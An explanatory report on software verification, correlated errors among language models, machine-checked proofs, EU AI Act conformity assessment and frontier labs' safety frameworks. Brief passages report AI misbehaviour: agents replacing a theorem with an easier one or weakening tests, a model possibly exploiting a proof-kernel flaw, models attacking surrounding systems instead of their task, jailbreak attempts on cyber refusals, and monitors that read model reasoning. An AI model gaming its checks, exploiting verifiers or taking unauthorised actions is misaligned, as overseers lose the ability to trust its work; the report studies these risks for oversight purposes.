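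*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

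Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one version, and these common faults appeared in versions from both universities. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

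Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also reported that identical faults had been rare in their own six-version experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which included one of the critics on its team and reached the same conclusion as theirs.

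The reply was largely right, though the original result covers one small program, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to it. Separate versions still helped in their data. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while a majority of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, or about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed several hundred times less often than a single version.

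Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates the most critical systems need, because the tests would take far too long.

### How alike are language models?

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the idea again. The lower cost also makes it easy to have a second or third model check the first.

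Models appear to share more mistakes than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

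*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For the three models this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a legal exam. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer.

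Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, so as models improve, a second good model becomes less likely to catch the first one's remaining mistakes.

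These measurements come from exams and forecasts, and some of the models are old. An exam offers only a few wrong answers, so some agreement is inevitable. Writing a test is also a different task from writing the program, which may be why a verifier could improve on the builder in Sion and April's study even though both were the same model. But anyone who wants credit for using a second model still has to measure how much the faults missed by the two models overlap, and inserting deliberate faults is a practical way to do it.

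A verifier can also be biased. Sion and April cite research in which language models favoured their own text when evaluating it against other text. This bias is a greater danger when a model judges a program by reading it than when it writes a test that the program passes or fails. But a model biased towards work like its own may still write lenient tests.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Some checks require no judgement from the checker. In a proof assistant, an author states a theorem about a program and writes the proof in a formal language. Finding the proof may take great skill, but a small core called the kernel can check it by applying fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the previous ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best applications of language models, because it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, since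 the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds such libraries unusual inputs to make them crash. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that supply the inputs, and Claude proved theorems about 239 of these harnesses.

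According to *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifications for this kind of work, the theorem establishes that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, with no failed internal check and no memory-safety violation, such as writing outside its allowed memory. No amount of testing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. No one will read them all, but no one needs to, because the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked every proof. Anthropic's own model wrote the proofs and Anthropic announced the result, so Claude's opinion of the code would be weak evidence. The kernel's check is stronger because it doesn't depend on Claude's training data or on Anthropic's interest in the outcome.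 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited others to verify them.

This kind of confirmation also does not depend on how capable the model is. A better model would find more proofs in less time, while a worse one would mostly fail. Every proof would have to satisfy the same rules, so no one has to decide how far to trust the model that wrote it.

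### Is it the right theorem?

A payment service can charge every customer twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says more generally that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of its own purpose, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes does not rule them out. Some of the OSS-Fuzz harnesses also check other properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the proofs then cover those too. But people wrote the harnesses for testing, and *Pre-QED* questions whether they are a good basis for verification.

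In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but MCAS supports their point, since a proof that it met its detailed requirements would have been valid even though the system was unsafe.

An agent that may edit the theorem it has to prove can still cheat by replacing it with an easier one, much as it might weaken an inconvenient test. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) therefore kept specifications under human control while agents wrote the proofs for parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for one function, and the work exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the code. A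 proof about the decoder's source code would not have revealed the backdoor that an attacker hid in the library's build process in 2024.

### Is the checker sound?

A flaw in the kernel could let it accept a false theorem. Kleppmann thinks this very unlikely, since the kernel is small and has itself undergone verification. But a flaw is more dangerous when the author is capable, because an agent that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its work might eventually exploit a flaw that no human author would have noticed. Checking the proofs with a second, separately written kernel would help, but the two kernels' error probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs don't fail independently.

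Users have to trust more than the kernel. The proofs for the 123 libraries are about programs compiled for a RISC-V processor, and they assume that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. Most computers that use these libraries have other processors, which run different compiled code.

kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes what can go wrong around a sound proof. The program lean-zip compresses and decompresses files, and its authors had proved that this part works correctly in Lean, another proof assistant. They had proved nothing about the part that opens the archive, which took a file size from an untrusted source and reserved that much memory without checking it. A second bug, a memory overflow, was in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that Lean programs need in order to run. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct,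 so the theorems about lean-zip were true and the running program was still unsafe.

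## The EU AI Act: who assesses high-risk systems

A proof kernel can confirm that a program never crashes, but not that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, because people disagree about what fairness means. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers harm to both people's health and their rights. It requires a good deal of evidence before a "high-risk" system goes on sale. For most of these systems, the company that produces the evidence also decides whether it is good enough.

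Those rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Classification by intended use

The version of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, which includes the 2026 changes, gives two ways for a system to be high-risk:

- **Products (Annex I).** The system is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. Medical devices, lifts and toys are on the list.
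- **Uses (Annex III).** The system has a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Both depend on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A hospital could therefore buy three products built on the same language model, and the law would treat each differently, whatever their benchmark scores. A tool that drafts meeting notes is not high-risk, but one that ranks applicants for nursing jobs is high-risk under Annex III, and one that recommends drug doses is high-risk under Annex I.

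According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for models depend partly on a threshold of training computation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system marketed for almost any purpose as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, particularly if the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by selling a general-purpose assistant and leaving its uses vague. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Capability can therefore affect classification indirectly, since a model that becomes good enough to screen applicants may bring a vaguely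 described product into the high-risk class.

Customers can also become providers. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, so the employer takes on the provider's duties.

An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. An Annex III system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their likely performance at work, is always high-risk. The provider makes this judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasoning, but the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so outsiders will find it harder to notice a doubtful claim. Boeing's rating of MCAS showed that such a judgement can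 have serious consequences.

### What the provider has to do

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the Act contains substantive requirements as well as risk classes. The main duties of a high-risk provider are to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it (Article 9);
- use suitable data, check them for bias, and state what they are assumed to measure (Article 10);
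- keep technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- give users adequate instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it (Articles 13 and 14);
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- run a quality management system (Article 17);
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73).

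### Internal control or a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
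|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| All other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law specifies |
| Aircraft, cars and, since the Omnibus, machinery | The sector's own system, with most of the AI Act not applying directly |

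The provider's own assessment is called internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the procedure in about 100 words. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that development and monitoring match that documentation. The procedure does not require anyone other than the developer to do the checking. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires an independent person to do the assessment even at SIL 1, its lowest level.

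A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can require more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also examine the trained model, but only after every other reasonable method has proved insufficient. It must refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the requirements. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

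Assessment by a notified body is a much stronger check than internal control, but the body is not fully independent financially, because the provider chooses it and pays its fees. A provider may not apply to two bodies at once, so it cannot keep the more favorable of two parallel assessments, but it can still apply first to the body it expects to be lenient.

The Omnibus improves the arrangement for some systems by making the Commission responsible for any outside assessment they need. These systems include most biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment if the work is poor, although the provider still pays.

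### Two products, two kinds of confirmation

The tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs falls under Annex III because it is used in recruitment, and no exemption is available because it profiles people. The provider tests the tool, writes the documentation and carries out internal control. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that shows compliance with EU law, and registers the tool. No outside body has to confirm any of this before the tool is used. A national market surveillance authority can investigate later and impose fines.

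Deciding what the scores mean may be the hardest part of the assessment. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer might take a low score as a sign of poor diligence, even though people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The system could predict departures very accurately without measuring diligence at all. Article 10 requires providers to consider what their data represent, but under internal control, a provider that has confused retention with diligence would have to find that mistake itself.

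The dosing software also falls under EU medical device law, which has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body, and it is class III if a wrong decision could kill someone. The same notified body also checks the software against the AI Act.

| What needs confirming | Recruitment tool | Dosing software |
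|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Provider | Notified body |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Notified body |
| Test results | Provider | Notified body, which can run its own tests |
| Permission to sell | Provider's own declaration | Provider's declaration, after a notified body's certificate |
| Continued compliance | Provider, with possible checks by authorities | The same, plus audits by the notified body |

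The Omnibus slightly strengthened the requirements in the second column. The original Article 43 gave notified bodies access to data and models when they assessed such products. The new version also explicitly requires them to assess the AI quality management system and keep it under surveillance.

### How far does evidence grow with severity?

Severity helps determine whether a system is high-risk, but it has much less influence after that. DO-178C has five levels and IEC 61508 has four, whereas the AI Act has a single set of requirements for every high-risk system. Providers are supposed to adapt their risk management to the system's intended purpose, so a careful provider of dosing software would do more than a careful provider of an exam-marking tool, but the Act does not specify how much more.

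The choice of assessor is also only loosely related to severity. An AI safety component that helps run a city's water supply falls under Annex III, so its provider can assess it alone, even though a failure could poison thousands of people. A system that sorts people by biometric traits may need a notified body. There are good reasons to worry about biometrics, especially when police use them, but a regime based on severity would not let the provider of the water-supply component assess it alone. Medical-device law is closer to such a regime because it classifies devices partly by the harm they could do.

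Some requirements vary with the size of the company instead. Small and medium-sized firms, and now slightly larger ones, can submit simplified technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, they are still expected to maintain the necessary rigour. This is essential because a wrong dose from a small firm's system is just as dangerous.

The Act also sets few numerical limits on failure. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, and Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance. One company could allow its dosing software to be wrong once in 100 cases and another once in 100,000, and both could say they had tested properly.

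Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. European standards organisations write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Standards committees therefore largely decide how much evidence is enough. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the committees' work more open.

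### A proposal to certify failure rates

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed using numbers to fill the gap. They cite legal scholars who share the concern, including Martin Ebers, who argues that the Act's risk categories are rigid and that providers largely certify themselves.

Under the scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which that limit must hold, such as how much glare a car's camera should tolerate. The developer then uses the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to test whether the system stays within the limit. The tools require only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outsider could repeat the test without seeing the model's weights.

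RoMA starts with one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and, for each copy, records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would misclassify an altered copy. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

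Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong answer scores 0.20 on average across 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the network fails if the score passes 0.50. The failure point is then

(0.50 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 6

standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, the chance of a score that high is about 10⁻⁹, so 1,000 copies would seem to support the strictest target in aviation.

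Earlier tests of RoMA were encouraging, but at much higher failure rates. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of the exact answer in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On language models given text with typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality. RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases, against true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl accept that a result cannot support a formal certificate when the scores are not normally distributed.

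They also describe how the scheme would apply to a car's automatic emergency brake, dividing a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. The example illustrates the procedure; they did not measure a real brake's failure rate.

The main weakness is that, at the 10⁻⁹ target, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a region with no data. In the illustration above, the highest of 1,000 scores would probably be around 0.36. If one altered copy in a million caused a failure for some unrelated reason, a sample of 1,000 copies would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the true failure rate would be 1,000 times the estimated 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss narrow but catastrophic weaknesses. An error of 0.17 percentage points, as in one of the language-model tests, is small when the failure rate is 5% but 1.7 million times larger than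 10⁻⁹.

The margin for sampling error creates a further problem. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also used for runway signs. To measure a rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

*n* = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸

The test would take about 84,000 years at a million photographs a second. A limit of one failure in 1,000 is more practical and needs about 2.6 million photographs. But a developer could support the same limit, without assuming a normal distribution, with 4,603 randomly chosen and altered photographs if the network got every one right. The simpler method therefore needs fewer photographs at modest targets, but neither method is practical at the strictest ones.

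gRoMA also scores only photographs that the network classifies correctly to begin with. A network that missed one pedestrian in 20 in perfect light could still get an excellent robustness score for the other 19. The certificate would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

For most Annex III systems, the larger difficulty is defining a failure. A recruitment tool might give every slightly reworded version of a CV the same score and still be unfair. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from the scheme, which also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range.

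The proposal's first stage is its most useful part, and it doesn't depend on RoMA. If an authority set the acceptable failure rate before testing, providers could no longer choose a threshold that their system already met. Outsiders could repeat the test after each update, but Levy and Perl assign it to the developer, so someone would still have to require repeat tests.

### The case for self-assessment

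The usual argument for internal control is cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the rules for certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That is 24 to 40 cents per applicant for a tool that screens 100,000 applicants, but a serious expense for a start-up with three customers. A mandatory outside assessment could add to it. Delay is also a concern, because AI products change often and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

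There may also be too few notified bodies to assess AI in safety-critical systems, according to Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*. They add that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing these systems, though they have one for conventional software. They propose that developers supply a structured argument linking each safety claim to its evidence, so that the assessor can examine one piece at a time. Until methods like this mature, sending every recruitment tool to a notified body might produce long queues and superficial certificates.

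These are good reasons to introduce outside assessment gradually, but they do not justify leaving it out permanently for the most dangerous uses. Article 43 already allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors. The Commission could sensibly start with safety components for water and electricity, since there are fewer of them than recruitment tools and their failures could do more harm.

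Supporters of self-assessment can also point to enforcement after sale. Authorities can demand documents and fine a provider that breaks the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. This enforcement gives companies a reason to be honest, but it works best when failures are visible. A wrong dose of medicine may lead to an investigation, while a rejected applicant usually doesn't know the reason and cannot compare the decision with thousands of others to see a pattern.

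### The delayed timetable

The rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them when it took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's reasons for the delay included late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product laws can replace AI Act duties |
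| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses |
| 27 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product-sector notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to Annex I products, and equivalent requirements to machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Other systems already on the market may not have to comply even then. If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the new rules for as long as the design stayed essentially the same. Frequent updates may shorten that period, but the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

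The supporting guidance is also late. The Commission was due to explain how to classify systems by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

To speed up the designation of notified bodies, the Omnibus lets organisations that already assess products such as medical devices apply once under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law provides for a single application. Each designation must specify the types of AI the body is competent to assess. Image-processing systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents have separate codes, so a body that knows heart monitors well cannot automatically assess a language model that recommends doses.

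If no harmonised standards or Commission-approved substitutes are available by 2 December 2027, a notified body will have to assess new high-risk biometric systems. Providers of recruitment tools will still assess their own systems, but without an official standard to assess them against.

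## AI companies' safety frameworks: requirements set by capability

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have written their own safety frameworks based on what a model can do, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules are based on what a product is for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted 12 companies with such a framework. The frameworks cover catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and leave everyday failures to other policies.

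The frameworks follow much the same sequence. The company names a capability that would be dangerous without extra protection, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has the capability or comes close. The last step is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each do internally.

### Thresholds, safeguards and decisions

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
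|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Preparedness Framework (OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026) |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
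| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group (2025 version) |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", each defined as the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Google tests a new model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", so that it should have warning before a model reaches a critical level between assessments.

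A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Google also recommends security levels for developers to meet in protecting the model's weights, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. It recommends "security level 2+" for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These require a risk assessment but no safety case.

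Google requires stronger safeguards and more evidence as severity increases, as IEC 61508 does, but it does not require a more independent checker. An internal body approves the release at every level, and Google does not say who sits on it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the governance section thin.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less firm. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful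 developers set the pace.

Google similarly considers whether rival models already offer the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards. This reasoning has some merit, because an attacker who can't get help from one model can try another, whereas making Boeing's planes safer prevents crashes whatever Airbus does. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they could all lower their standards together. Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, but if their case depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

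### From a cyber test to a "Critical" rating

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

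On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to tighten its controls. By 1 September, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra was Critical, and it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

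The rating required protection against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added automatic detection, and at first restricted its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring for unauthorised actions, both inside the company and in public use, that reads the model's reasoning and can stop its work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Such overhead gives a company some reason to hope its model falls below the threshold.

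The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on 1 December that its test results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12. Twelve successes in a row rule out a true success rate below 78% at 95% confidence, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. AISI reached its conclusion even though nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

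OpenAI had already rated the models Critical, so the results did not trigger new safeguards. But the results make it much harder for OpenAI to relax its existing safeguards by arguing that the rating was too cautious.

AISI is not part of OpenAI and designed the test itself, so this was independent verification, but of the danger and not of the protection. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI could release Astra only if the safeguards worked, and its evidence for that came mostly from its own tests. On a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once with probability

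1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI has other safeguards to catch requests that the model should refuse but doesn't, so the figure that matters is how often a request gets past every safeguard.

OpenAI also tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

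### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much harder to observe than whether a network has been compromised. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing a substantial part of the research. In Anthropic's illustration, effective training scale normally improves ninefold in a year, so a year at double speed would bring two years' worth of improvement, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

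In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts what happened when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the unredacted report. METR calculated from the report's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In terms of Anthropic's illustration, that is

9^1.97 ≈ 76

times in a year instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

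On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's overall rate of progress and the second concerns a particular model.

It makes sense for a company to act on forecasts of faster progress, because benchmarks show it only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for proof would add its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder to verify than a test result, and Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts from the public.

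Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans that include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Outside review also becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic judges to be over the threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not assess the conclusions. The November decision concerned future models, so it did not settle whether any existing model met the first of these conditions. The trust can request a review in other cases, but whether review is compulsory depends on Anthropic's own judgements, much as the FAA's scrutiny of MCAS depended on Boeing's hazard rating.

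### The EU's compute threshold

EU lawmakers chose a threshold that requires no test of the model at all. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common estimate for language models is

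training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls under stricter duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

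A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, and careless testing cannot lower it. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In an illustration, Anthropic assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the threshold. The count also leaves out the tools a model can use and how long it may work on a problem after release.

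The EU AI Act allows for some errors in classifying models by training compute. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a small model that falls below it is not necessarily safe to run a water supply.

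### Why start from capability?

The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before most of its uses exist. The developer therefore cannot collect evidence for each use, but can test the model's capabilities before release.

A model's capabilities also limit some of the harm it can cause. If attackers lack the expertise for a biological attack and the model cannot supply it, they cannot get it from the model even by stealing the weights and removing every safeguard. Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. A classification based on intended purpose offers no such protection, because a thief has no reason to follow the provider's instructions.

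Waiting for experience before setting requirements would also be dangerous. Aviation improved its rules after accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, leaving little opportunity to learn from the first one. If a model could help cause a pandemic, its developer needs safeguards before anyone tries to use it that way.

The inability argument is the strongest of these, but it covers only harms that require the missing capability, and it works only if the tests have found everything the model can do.

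### What capability tests leave out

Tests often find less than a determined user would. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The difference can be large. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability

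1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

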